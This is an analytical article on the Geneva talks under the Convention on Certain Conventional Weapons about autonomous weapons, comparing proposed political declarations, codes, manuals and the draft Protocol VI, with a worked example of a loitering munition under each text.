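# Proposals for a non-binding code of conduct on autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

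## The Geneva talks and the legal forms a result could take

Since 2017 a group of government experts in Geneva has discussed what rules, if any, should govern weapons that select and attack targets without a person making the decision each time. Some proposals call for a non-binding text, which could be a political declaration, a code of conduct, a manual or a set of good practices. The main backers of this approach have been the United States, the United Kingdom and several allies, some of which want it instead of a treaty and others as a step towards one. Most states want binding rules. By September 2026, 130 had expressed general support for them, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In November 2026 the states in the talks ordered work on an "instrument" and left its legal force undecided.

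### How the convention makes rules

The talks take place under the United Nations' 1980 *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, known as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The main treaty contains almost no rules about particular weapons. Those rules are in protocols annexed to the treaty, and each state chooses which protocols to accept, with a minimum of two when it joins. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that consent.

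Membership therefore varies by protocol. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties to the convention in March 2025, but only 111 to the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 to the one on explosive remnants of war. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are parties to the convention, but Iran and North Korea are not.

The convention has five protocols. The original three, from 1980, cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The parties adopted a protocol on blinding lasers on 13 October 1995 and the *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* on 28 November 2003, and have added none since.

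The parties decide by consensus, which means that a text passes only if no party objects. The word "consensus" does not appear in the 1980 treaty. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, can have a conference convened to consider a new protocol, but the treaty does not specify how that conference should vote. The consensus rule comes from the parties' practice and from the mandates they write for their meetings. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that year's meeting of the parties contains one such mandate, for the experts on autonomous weapons. It also records that the chair proposed a revised agenda after consultations on adding an item about respect for the laws of war, and that the meeting kept the old agenda because there was no consensus on the new one.

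Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described a low common denominator as the likely basis of any deal. The veto applies to the adoption of a text, before any state has to decide whether to be bound, so a government with no intention of joining a protocol can still keep the others from adopting it under the CCW. Willing states concluded the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) as separate treaties outside the convention.

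### The expert group and the weapons it discusses

The parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2014, at the first of three yearly informal meetings of experts. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference (the parties hold one about every five years) set up the Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, to continue the work. Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, report that the group first met in November 2017, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, after an earlier session was cancelled because of financial problems.

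The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is open to every party to the convention, as Bruun points out in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. Observers and campaign groups also contribute, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the laws of war. The group can only make recommendations. It must agree on its report by consensus, and the annual meeting of the parties or a review conference then decides, also by consensus, what to do with it. Any party can therefore block a proposal at either stage, whether the proposal is binding or not.

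Bruun writes that the GGE has been split from the start over whether existing international law is clear enough for these weapons or whether they need new rules, standards or best practices. The group's later mandates did not settle the question. The 2023 mandate called for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", wording that let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft.

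The CCW talks concern lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but for years the parties could not agree on what the term covered. Gill steered the 2017 session away from definitions because earlier discussions had stalled over them. States disagreed about whether to include defensive systems and systems already in service. In 2021 the GGE considered banning "fully" autonomous weapons and regulating "partially" autonomous ones, but several delegations doubted that anyone could distinguish the two in practice. States also disagreed about the word "lethal". India, Israel and Russia insisted on it, but most states wanted to drop it, and some of them pointed out that a weapon can be unlawful even if it kills no one.

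The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* kept the word "lethal" but removed most of its effect. It characterized a LAWS as an integrated combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by a human operator. A system would still count if it could also be used only to damage objects or cause injury, or if its operator had set the target's parameters beforehand.

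The GGE adopted a revised characterization with its final report on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) presented it as a definition, but the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, more cautiously called it a "working characterization". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. The chair also distinguished two ways of assigning targets. Personnel may select a specific group, such as one particular formation, or they may name only a category and leave the system to determine which objects belong to it. In the second case, the system remains a LAWS. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which is a fair question because states accepted the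 wording without prejudice to later understandings. A capability test is also broad, and the more existing systems a characterization covers, the more a binding rule based on it would affect armed forces.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed early on that it applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Four IHL requirements recur throughout the proposals.

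The rule of distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires planners and commanders, before and during an attack, to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. In a legal review, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon examines whether its use would violate the state's obligations. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I of 1977 (an addition to the Geneva Conventions, unconnected with the CCW's own protocols) requires its parties to carry out such reviews. Neither Türkiye nor the United States has joined that protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under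 its own defence policy.

Participants disagree about what these rules require when a machine selects targets. Bruun reports that in 2021 Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that compliance requires value judgements that cannot be delegated to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks could even improve compliance. This disagreement matters for the choice of form. If the first group is right, a text on human control could restate existing law, and the rules it restated would be binding even if the text was not. If the second group is right, a general duty of human control would be new, and a non-binding text could recommend it but not impose it.

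### From a protocol to no new measure

A protocol is the strongest result under discussion. The CCW's parties must adopt the text by consensus, and each state then decides whether to be bound by it. A state that is bound and breaks a rule violates international law, and must stop and make reparation for the injury it has caused. Under Article 9, withdrawal takes effect only after a year, and if the state is then in an armed conflict, its obligations last at least until the conflict ends.

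Supervision under the convention is much weaker than the obligations. The 1980 treaty provides for no inspectors and no court, but its protocols usually involve reporting. Parties to the amended landmine protocol and the protocol on explosive remnants hold regular conferences and submit national reports, and the CCW's parties have called on one another to report each year on compliance with the convention as a whole. The 2017 meeting had reports from 57 states, when the convention had about 125 parties.

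A protocol can include non-binding parts. The protocol on explosive remnants of war, for example, has a technical annex of "voluntary best practices" for making munitions more reliable. In November 2026, negotiators briefly considered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements, according to Løvold's (2026) report from the talks, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

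A political declaration is a joint statement of what governments intend to do. France and Germany suggested one on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2017. The CCW can adopt a declaration only if no party objects. A group of governments can also issue one elsewhere, but only those that endorse it make a commitment. Breaking that commitment does not in itself violate international law. Other governments may protest and cite the text, but it gives them no legal claim. If the same act also violates international humanitarian law, the claim rests on that law. The drafters decide whether to include reporting, and a declaration may have none or provide only for follow-up meetings.

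Any state in the CCW could still veto a non-binding instrument. In March 2026 ThePrint reported that In den Bosch thought consensus was hard to secure even on non-binding elements.

A code of conduct has the same legal standing as a declaration, and diplomats sometimes use the two names interchangeably. They differ mostly in detail. A declaration can stop at principles, whereas a code lists practices, such as how to test a system or train its operators, that outsiders can compare with a state's behaviour. States usually subscribe one by one. Breaching a code, like breaching a declaration, has only political consequences, but a code can include reporting. States that subscribe to the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles, for example, are expected to submit annual declarations and give advance notice of launches.

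Manuals and compendiums come a step lower because they explain law or collect practice without making commitments. Experts can write one without any state's consent. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, did roughly this with a field manual of scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, each with questions about whether using a LAWS would comply with IHL. The GGE would again need consensus to issue such a document itself. A manual adds no obligations to the existing law it describes, and reporting seldom goes beyond a voluntary exchange of practice. The form can still be contentious. When the GGE considered a compendium of the IHL on autonomous weapons in 2021, Palestine and the Philippines were among those who worried that it would give the impression that IHL was already sufficient.

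The last possibility is no new measure, which under a consensus rule is the default if the parties cannot agree on anything else. IHL would still bind states, and national weapon reviews and the CCW's compliance reports would continue. Some governments would find this outcome acceptable in its own right. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions and wanted to let each state decide the forms of human control.

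### How a non-binding text can have effects

The difference between binding and non-binding instruments is clear when a state breaches one, but much less clear otherwise, partly because non-binding agreements can affect how treaties are interpreted. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an interpreter takes into account any later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means, together with later practice that establishes such agreement. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that such an agreement need not be legally binding. A declaration on how to apply the rule of precautions to LAWS could therefore influence how lawyers read that rule. But the declaration would have to express a common understanding among the parties to Additional Protocol I, which contains the rule, and they are not the same group of states as the parties to the CCW.

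Customary law offers a second route, since it binds states without a treaty. It forms when states follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. A text saying that governments "should" do something is weak evidence of that belief, while "must" is better evidence if they mean it as a statement of law.

On 4 September 2026, before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye placed on record that the elements in it created no new obligations. It took the word "must" to reflect only duties that each state already had, and it did not accept that the passages using the word stated settled customary law. It also said that references to control and human judgment did not create a new legal standard. Türkiye would join the consensus on the text as "a technical reference". One government's caution does not show that a non-binding text has ever changed the law on autonomous weapons, but it suggests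 that at least one foreign ministry considers the possibility real enough to guard against. The statement also gives Türkiye some protection, because it makes it harder for a lawyer to argue that all the parties shared an understanding.

The third route is through the armed forces. A defence ministry can copy an international commitment into its training, rules of engagement or supplier requirements, which officers and contractors must then follow as domestic instructions. A code written into a purchasing contract can shape a weapon before it is used. A note on UNODA's page for the 2026 GGE, announcing a briefing by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes procurement as the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines are to interact. However, a ministry can normally change its own instructions at any time, whereas leaving a CCW protocol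 requires a year's notice.

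## What the proposed texts say

### The Franco-German paper of 2017

France and Germany submitted a joint working paper to the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in November 2017. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme, lists it as WP.4 in *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In one of the programme's daily bulletins from the talks, *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, Acheson (2017) wrote that the two governments thought a prohibition premature, preferred a political declaration, and also suggested a politically binding code of conduct and a body of technical experts within the CCW. According to Wareham's (2018) *Report on Activities*, the CCW was to produce the declaration and the code the following year.

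The declaration would have affirmed the importance of human control over weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban instead. Switzerland supported the idea in principle and thought a declaration could also describe the characteristics of autonomous weapons and commit states to a certain level of human control. The experts would have followed the technology. Reaching Critical Will recorded that Latvia and Poland backed that part of the plan and suggested that the experts report to the GGE.

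The European Union, Belgium and Spain also supported the proposal, and Japan called the paper "persuasive and valuable". But the United States and the United Kingdom, which later did most to promote a non-binding text, did not want one in 2017. The United States told the session that it supported neither a politically nor a legally binding agreement at that time. Wareham lists both states, along with Israel and Russia, as strongly opposed even to discussing politically binding measures. China rejected both a declaration and a code.

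### The eleven guiding principles of 2019

France and Germany drafted a political declaration in 2018, and the German Federal Foreign Office later said that many of its proposals had found their way into a set of guiding principles. The GGE had ten "possible" principles by the end of that year. The CCW's parties adopted eleven in November 2019, and the only addition was a paragraph on human-machine interaction, as Article 36 (2019) pointed out. (Article 36 is a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapon reviews.)

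Eight of the principles concern the weapons themselves. International humanitarian law (IHL) applies to them in full. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The weapons must also operate within a responsible chain of command. States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, and they should consider the risks of hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation. Risk assessment should be part of design and testing. States should also consider how the technology could help them comply with IHL. The added principle is that the interaction between people and machines should ensure lawful use. It leaves the amount of human involvement to "a range of factors", such as the operational context and the capabilities of the system.

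The other three principles are about diplomacy: policy measures should not treat the technology as if it were human, they should not hamper its peaceful uses, and the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject.

France and Germany also used the principles outside the CCW. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), their foreign ministers and dozens of others endorsed a declaration at the United Nations on 26 September 2019 through the Alliance for Multilateralism, which the two countries led. The declaration, with the *Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* attached, called on states to help develop an "effective and comprehensive normative and operational framework" in the GGE. It also encouraged them to expand the principles and promote them worldwide.

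The principles include no reporting requirement, deadline or follow-up meeting, and most are too general for an outsider to tell whether a state is following them. The German Foreign Office nevertheless described them as "the first politically binding regulations" on the subject.

A more specific Franco-German outline followed in September 2021. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison for UNIDIR, describes it as a framework of measures for states to carry out nationally. It would have prohibited weapons that operate outside a responsible human chain of command. For other autonomous weapons, a person would have to approve any substantial change to a mission's parameters, and operators would keep a communication link and the ability to deactivate the weapon unless this was technically impossible.

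### The British proposal for a manual

The United Kingdom had changed its position by March 2022, when it proposed that the GGE commission a manual. The official version of the proposal, *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022), is dated 8 August. The manual was to be an "authoritative and comprehensive statement" of how IHL applies to these weapons, together with agreed best practice. The paper cites as models the Montreux Document on private military and security companies, the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations and the San Remo Manual on war at sea.

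The United Kingdom wanted the GGE to own this manual, unlike the Tallinn and San Remo manuals, which independent experts wrote. The whole group would therefore need to agree on each passage. Volunteer states could draft the chapters in sub-groups. A separate panel of perhaps 15 to 20 lawyers, engineers, academics and people from industry could advise on the practical effects of autonomy, but its findings would not bind the GGE. Where states could not agree on a practice, the manual could list their different methods, provided each was designed to ensure compliance with IHL.

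An annex outlines the contents under eight headings, which run from the basic rules of IHL through political control, research, testing, training, legal review and deployment to analysis after use. Most of the annex consists of questions, such as what failure rate is acceptable in testing, whether machine learning makes a second legal review necessary, when a commander might want to abort an attack, and where human control must be present. The United Kingdom deliberately left the answers to the parties.

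The summary of IHL is more definite. It states that distinguishing civilians from combatants requires the ability to observe, recognise and exercise situational judgement, and that deploying an autonomous system without regard to those requirements is unlawful. Proportionality requires a "qualitative, subjective and strategic appreciation" of the expected military advantage and of the attack's impact. Commanders may use an autonomous system to help them take precautions, but cannot transfer the duty to it. These sentences lean towards the view that existing law requires human judgement, which several other governments dispute.

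Like any manual, the United Kingdom's would not have bound states, but the United Kingdom expected it to encourage national regulations. It offered the manual "without prejudice" to other proposals.

### Principles and Good Practices

The United States called for a code of conduct in December 2021. In March 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing the text that comes closest to one, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). All the CCW's parties would adopt it together. Many of its 36 numbered paragraphs end by citing the earlier GGE report their wording comes from, and the preamble reprints the eleven guiding principles.

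Paragraphs 16 to 21 use the firmest language, usually "must". Under paragraph 16, a state must not use a weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or is otherwise incapable of lawful use. Paragraph 18 requires commanders and operators to apply IHL through a responsible chain of command, and adds that compliance depends on humans making "certain judgements in good faith" based on the information they have. Paragraphs 19, 20 and 21 restate the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. IHL already imposes all these rules on states, so adopting the text would not add to their obligations.

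Paragraph 17 goes a little further than the rules around it because it deals with design, while they mostly concern use. States must not design weapons to attack civilians, or to cause incidental harm that would "invariably" be excessive. They must not design autonomous functions for attacks that would fall outside the responsibility of the human command. They are also to develop weapons whose effects users can anticipate and control, as far as distinction and proportionality require. A competent legal review should catch most weapons that fail these tests, since it would find no lawful use for them. "Invariably" also sets a very high threshold, so a weapon designed to cause excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten would not breach the rule on incidental harm.

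Some sentences that use "must" go beyond existing law. Paragraphs 33 and 34 use the word to require certification procedures that cover all likely uses and to require that research bring in outside perspectives, for instance through independent ethics reviews. Both duties apply only "where feasible and appropriate", and IHL contains no general rule requiring either.

Paragraphs 26, 30 and 35 contain the practices that would make the text a code of conduct, and in them the verb changes to "can". Paragraph 26 lists twelve practices that "can strengthen compliance". They include legal reviews, tests in realistic conditions, protection against hacking, controls that operators readily understand, training, suitable rules of engagement, and reporting and investigating incidents that may involve violations. Paragraph 30 describes a good legal review, in which the reviewers understand what the weapon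 can and cannot do, check it against the planned uses and recommend practical safeguards. Paragraph 35 lists ways to reduce the risk of attacking the wrong target. States can limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of an operation, or operators' tendency to trust a machine too readily. They can also use munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves.

The implementation clause, paragraph 36, is weak. The parties "intend to" implement the principles and practices "as appropriate" within their national systems. They also intend to share their policies and experience "on a voluntary basis", bearing in mind national security and commercial secrets, and to keep the text under review and develop it by consensus. A government could adopt the document, decide that none of the voluntary practices was appropriate for its forces, report nothing and still act consistently with paragraph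 36. The Hague Code is also non-binding, but it is stricter because it calls for annual declarations.

### One munition under the Principles and Good Practices

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference between the "must" and "can" paragraphs. An army buys a munition that circles over an area, searches for one model of armoured troop carrier and dives at the first one it recognizes. A commander sends it over a rectangle of farmland for two hours, with no particular vehicle in mind.

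According to paragraph 11, the text "may be of particular relevance" when an operator relies on autonomous functions to select and engage targets with lethal force and has not identified a specific target before activation. This applies here because the commander has chosen a category of vehicle, a place and a time, and the munition's software will choose the individual vehicle.

Paragraph 17 applies while engineers are still developing the munition. It bans designing weapons to attack civilians or to cause invariably excessive harm, which is easy to comply with here because attacking troop carriers is a lawful purpose. The army must also be able to anticipate and control the munition's effects to the extent that IHL requires. The text sets no maximum error rate, but in practice the army would need to know how often the software mistakes a lorry or a combine harvester for a carrier, and how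 the munition behaves in rain, in smoke or after losing satellite navigation.

Before the launch, the commander must direct the attack only at military objectives, as paragraph 19 requires. An enemy troop carrier is normally one, but some armies also use the same model as an ambulance, and IHL protects medical vehicles. If ambulances of that model are operating in the rectangle and the software cannot recognize them, the commander must choose another area or another weapon.

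Proportionality, in paragraph 20, is harder to apply because the commander must compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage without knowing which carrier the munition will find or who will be standing next to it. The estimate has to cover the whole rectangle for the full two hours. If a column of refugees turns onto the road after ninety minutes, an estimate that was reasonable at launch may no longer hold.

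Under paragraph 21 the commander must take feasible precautions, such as studying recent images, drawing the rectangle away from a village or waiting until the road is quiet. Another precaution would be to call off the attack when the refugees appear, but only if the munition has a radio link. The paragraph defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, so an army that bought the munition without a link could say that recalling it was not feasible.

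Buying the link falls under the voluntary paragraphs. Under paragraph 26, the army can test the munition against realistic decoys and civilian traffic, secure it against false navigation signals, train its operators in the software's limits and investigate a strike on the wrong vehicle. Under paragraph 35, it can restrict the munition's targets and the length and area of its search, and add a mechanism that destroys it after two hours. The single vehicle model, the rectangle and the time limit are already measures of this kind. However, the text sets no upper limit for any of them, so a two-day search over an entire province would not contradict paragraph 35, although it would make paragraphs 19 to 21 much harder to satisfy.

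The state therefore has to design and use the munition in accordance with paragraphs 16 to 21, and it already had to do almost everything they require. It may choose whether to adopt the tests, the training, the link and the self-destruct mechanism, unless IHL requires one of them in the circumstances.

### The same munition under the draft Protocol VI

A group of mostly Latin American states wanted much of this to be compulsory. Anand and Puscas list eight sponsors of the July 2022 draft treaty: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. El Salvador, Guatemala and Kazakhstan had joined them by 9 August, the date of the official version, *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). According to the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva, Ambassador Evan Garcia presented the draft as a way to keep machines and algorithms from taking over life-or-death decisions.

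The munition meets the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon system because it selects and engages targets without human intervention. The definition does not include the word "lethal", so it would also cover a version sent to destroy empty vehicles.

The main new element is "meaningful human control". Article 2 defines this as the degree of human judgment and intervention needed to preserve human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability. It includes the ability of operators to supervise the weapon effectively and to "deactivate, terminate, or abort" its operation. A munition that nobody can contact after launch would have great difficulty meeting that definition. A timer would not let an operator abort an attack if refugees appeared, although an army could cite it as a means of control because Article 3 mentions "remote or controlled deactivation". The munition would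 probably need a radio link, and the parties would still have to agree on what it should do if an enemy jammed the link.

The consequences of failing the test are probably less clear than the sponsors intended. Article 3 prohibits states from developing, producing, possessing, acquiring, deploying, transferring or using an autonomous weapon if its functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" its use does not comply with IHL or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, the ban applies only when both conditions are met. A munition that has no link to an operator but can reliably tell troop carriers from everything else might then escape the ban if used over empty desert. If either condition were enough, an army holding such munitions would have to give them up and could not sell them abroad. Anand and Puscas treat the lack of meaningful human control as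 a sufficient ground for prohibition, which fits the sponsors' stated purpose better than the literal reading does.

The next section of Article 3 makes that "and" less important. It requires each party to take measures to keep meaningful human control over any weapon with autonomy throughout its life cycle. Even if the ban did not cover the munition without a link, the army would have to restore human control over it or break the treaty. *Principles and Good Practices* would let the army keep the munition unchanged if it found lawful uses for it.

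Throughout the munition's service, the state would also have to set up rules for registering and tracking it, and ensure that it did not rely on data that could perpetuate social biases. Article 4 requires a legal review of any modification that changes the weapon's effects or use, including changes that result from self-learning. A software update that added a second vehicle model would very likely need such a review. *Principles and Good Practices* also provides for reviews of significant modifications, but lets each state decide how to conduct them.

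The draft is much stricter about disclosure. Each party must be transparent about "all aspects" of the development of autonomous weapons, with no exception for national security, although the neighbouring clause on outside perspectives in research has one. Few armed forces would readily publish how a munition recognizes its targets, because an enemy could use the information to disguise vehicles. Article 7 adds an annual conference and an annual compliance report, which the CCW's small secretariat would circulate to the other parties. A state that sent no report about the munition would breach the treaty, whereas paragraph 36 would allow it not to share the information.

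Article 6 would require each party to take legislative and other measures to prevent and suppress violations by people under its jurisdiction or control. For example, the state would need to be able to stop and punish an officer who disabled the abort function to save weight. States would consult each other about disputes, either directly or through the UN Secretary-General. Like the CCW, the draft provides for no inspectors or court, so other governments would depend largely on the army's account of what its munition did over the farmland.

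The draft protocol does not limit the duration or area of an attack, though such limits are the most important safeguards in this example and *Principles and Good Practices* recommends them. A party could argue that a two-day search was compatible with meaningful human control as long as an operator could supervise and abort it. Article 7 allows the parties to add more detail in a technical annex and update it regularly.

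## The case for a non-binding text and the case for a treaty

On 2 December 2021, eleven days before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference opened, the American official Josh Dorosin told the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that the best way to make progress was to develop a "non-binding code of conduct". He rejected a legally binding instrument and argued that a code would help states behave responsibly and comply with international law, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). In 2017 the United States had wanted neither a binding nor a non-binding agreement, but it now asked the parties to spend two years on a code. After the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the proposal had received little support. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the conference's mandate for 2022 supports its account, since the mandate limited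 the GGE to work on "possible measures" and did not mention a code.

### Whether existing law is enough

The American and British case rests on the view that international humanitarian law (IHL) already covers these weapons. In its 2020 statement to the GGE, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the United States saw no need for a treaty because "existing IHL provides a robust and coherent framework". In its 2023 statement on humanitarian law, *Item 5*, the United Kingdom reasoned that IHL applies whatever the technology because it regulates how an army uses a weapon and what effects the weapon has. On this view, states lack a shared grasp of the details. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the United States argued that a more precise understanding of IHL, which states can reach without a treaty, would improve weapon reviews, training and the assignment of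 responsibility.

Treaty supporters agree that international humanitarian law applies, but think it leaves too much open. In a briefing paper for the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) argued that telling a fighter from a civilian often means reading a person's conduct and intentions, for example when a soldier is trying to surrender. It also argued that proportionality requires a judgement about facts that can change just before an attack. It concluded that machines "programmed in advance" could not make either judgement, and that a treaty should require meaningful human control.

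Supporters of a code reply that IHL is concerned with results. The United States said in 2020 that the law does not require "human control" as such. South Korea and Japan argued in April 2022 that autonomous functions could reduce human error and harm to civilians. This part of the dispute is largely about how well the machines perform, and here the treaty side's argument has weakened over time, because machine-learning systems can recognize patterns that no programmer listed in advance. However, recognizing a surrender is a different task from deciding how many civilian deaths are acceptable in order to destroy a vehicle, and the question of who should make that decision remains even if sensors improve.

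The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted by Human Rights Watch, warns that because governments read IHL differently, some may develop and use weapons that others consider unlawful. This argument does not depend on the state of the technology. The GGE's disagreement over whether the law requires human judgement supports the warning. A code could in principle settle that question. The American-led *Principles and Good Practices* does not, because it requires only "certain judgements in good faith" and leaves open which ones a person must make and when.

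Some objections to autonomous weapons lie outside IHL. In 2021 Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand distinguished between whether an army can use a weapon lawfully and whether it should use it. Treaty supporters often connect the two questions through the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" protect people where no specific treaty does. The clause is weak support for a ban under existing law but a better reason to write new law. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) notes that the clause has never been used to ban a weapon and that its legal status is in doubt.

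### Speed

Backers also argue that states could agree on good practice sooner than on a treaty. At an online meeting in April 2022, Australia called *Principles and Good Practices* a "realistic deliverable" for that year, and the United States said the rival papers only described future work. France also thought the parties could adopt a code in 2022. Acheson (2022) supports a treaty but reports the exchange argument by argument in *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward*.

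Austria replied that the GGE did need results after so many years, but could not agree to just anything. Ireland was willing to work on codes once states had settled what to prohibit and regulate, and Palestine also wanted the treaty first. Panama asked what "good practices" could be based on when the states developing the weapons maintained that the weapons did not yet exist. The American statement of 2020 partly answers this, because most of the practices it lists apply to any weapon: a clear chain of command, realistic testing, training, and regular legal advice during development. But if the practices are this general, it is harder to claim that a code would add much.

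The United Kingdom argued in its 2023 *Item 5* statement on confidence-building measures that adopting shared practices would not preclude a treaty, and that a treaty would "not be a full stop" because armies would still need practical measures to carry it out. A code and a treaty are logically compatible, and Switzerland, which wanted binding rules, also expected codes and best practices to help implement them. But work on a code takes time away from work on a treaty, and the GGE had only ten days of formal meetings in 2022.

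The evidence that a non-binding text is quicker is also poor. In November 2021 the GGE's chair published a draft report that proposed a political declaration, to be followed by work on an instrument. Bruun reports that when the group debated it in December, India, Türkiye and the United States itself objected to the draft declaration as too far-reaching, while Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico wanted it to be more ambitious. The group turned the text into a chair's summary, which carried less weight. The CCW also did not adopt *Principles and Good Practices* in 2022. A code avoids the years that governments can take to ratify a treaty, but any delegation can still block its adoption.

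### Changing technology

In 2020 the United States warned against codifying conclusions that new technology would make obsolete, and preferred a format that states could keep refining. The United Kingdom made the same point in 2023, saying it wanted to avoid rules that would be outpaced "before the ink is dry". It also rejected the comparison with blinding lasers, arguing that the CCW banned those because of what they do to people, whereas autonomy is neither a type of weapon nor a type of effect.

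New Zealand had already answered a similar British objection in April 2022 by comparing drones to the Claymore, a mine that fires fragments in one direction. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines allows an army to use a Claymore if a soldier sets it off, but not if the victim does. The treaty thus restricts how the device is used without banning it. New Zealand argued that states could do the same with drones, which already operate in several modes depending on their software.

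A rule about who chooses the target, or how long a weapon may search without supervision, does not become obsolete when sensors improve. The British warning about obsolescence applies more strongly to a ban that names particular techniques or depends on a fixed level of autonomy. A code would also be less flexible than its backers suggest. *Principles and Good Practices* provides for further development by consensus, so any party could block a revision, as it could block an amendment to a protocol, although the revision would not need ratification.

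### Keeping the military powers in

The United Kingdom stays in the CCW because, in its view, rules have to bind the countries that will build the weapons. Its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, submitted in 2024, called the consensus rule "crucial" because every country developing such systems, or likely to, would need to take part in negotiating the rules. A treaty joined only by states without advanced arsenals would leave most of the weapons unregulated, and could put its members at a disadvantage in a war against a state that had not joined.

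In December 2021, Palestine objected that many of the governments that call the CCW the only appropriate forum also refuse to negotiate there (Acheson, 2021, *Good faith and ambition need apply*). It said that states that want a treaty therefore cannot get one inside the convention and are told not to seek one outside it.

Human Rights Watch adds that a treaty can influence states that never join. It cites the United States, which carried out only one cluster munition strike between the adoption of the 2008 ban and 2021. But the United States began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania, a party to the ban, left it in 2025. A treaty without the main military powers can make a weapon less acceptable, but governments that feel threatened may still want it.

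A code does not guarantee the participation of those powers either. Human Rights Watch named Russia, the United States, India and Israel as the states mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations at the 2021 conference. Of the four, only the United States was promoting a code.

According to Bruun, Russia opposed any new rules or norms but would accept a manual or compendium of existing law. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* describes both Russia and the United States as advocating a code of conduct. Bruun's account is more convincing because it cites the recording of a Russian statement from September 2021, and because a compendium would not require anything new of Russia. The Russian delegation also argued that there was no proper legal precedent for banning a whole class of weapons in advance. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers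 is close to such a precedent, although it covers a much narrower class.

India criticized the idea of a binding agreement, but it also found the GGE chair's non-binding recommendations of 2021 overly prescriptive and regarded weapon reviews as a national matter. It would object to a detailed code on the same grounds. Israel thought clarifying existing law and adopting some positive measures would be enough, and it opposed "human control" as the standard. Neither India nor Israel co-sponsored *Principles and Good Practices*.

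China's position is harder to classify. It supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) but not on developing them, and it defined them as indiscriminate weapons that have no human oversight and that nobody can switch off. The Congressional Research Service notes that international humanitarian law would already forbid such a weapon. A code was therefore most likely to keep the United States and its allies involved, five of which co-sponsored the American-led text.

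### What treaty supporters hold against a code

The most common complaint is that a code repeats what states already have to do. This is largely true of the firmest paragraphs in *Principles and Good Practices*. The backers do not really deny it, but they think armies comply better when the law comes with practical instructions. Argentina argued in April 2022 that countries that produce weapons have the staff and laboratories to review them, that countries that import weapons often do not, and that autonomous systems will widen the gap. It wanted a treaty to standardize the reviews. Austria doubted that voluntary exchanges would help much, because governments would share information about older systems and keep the newest ones secret.

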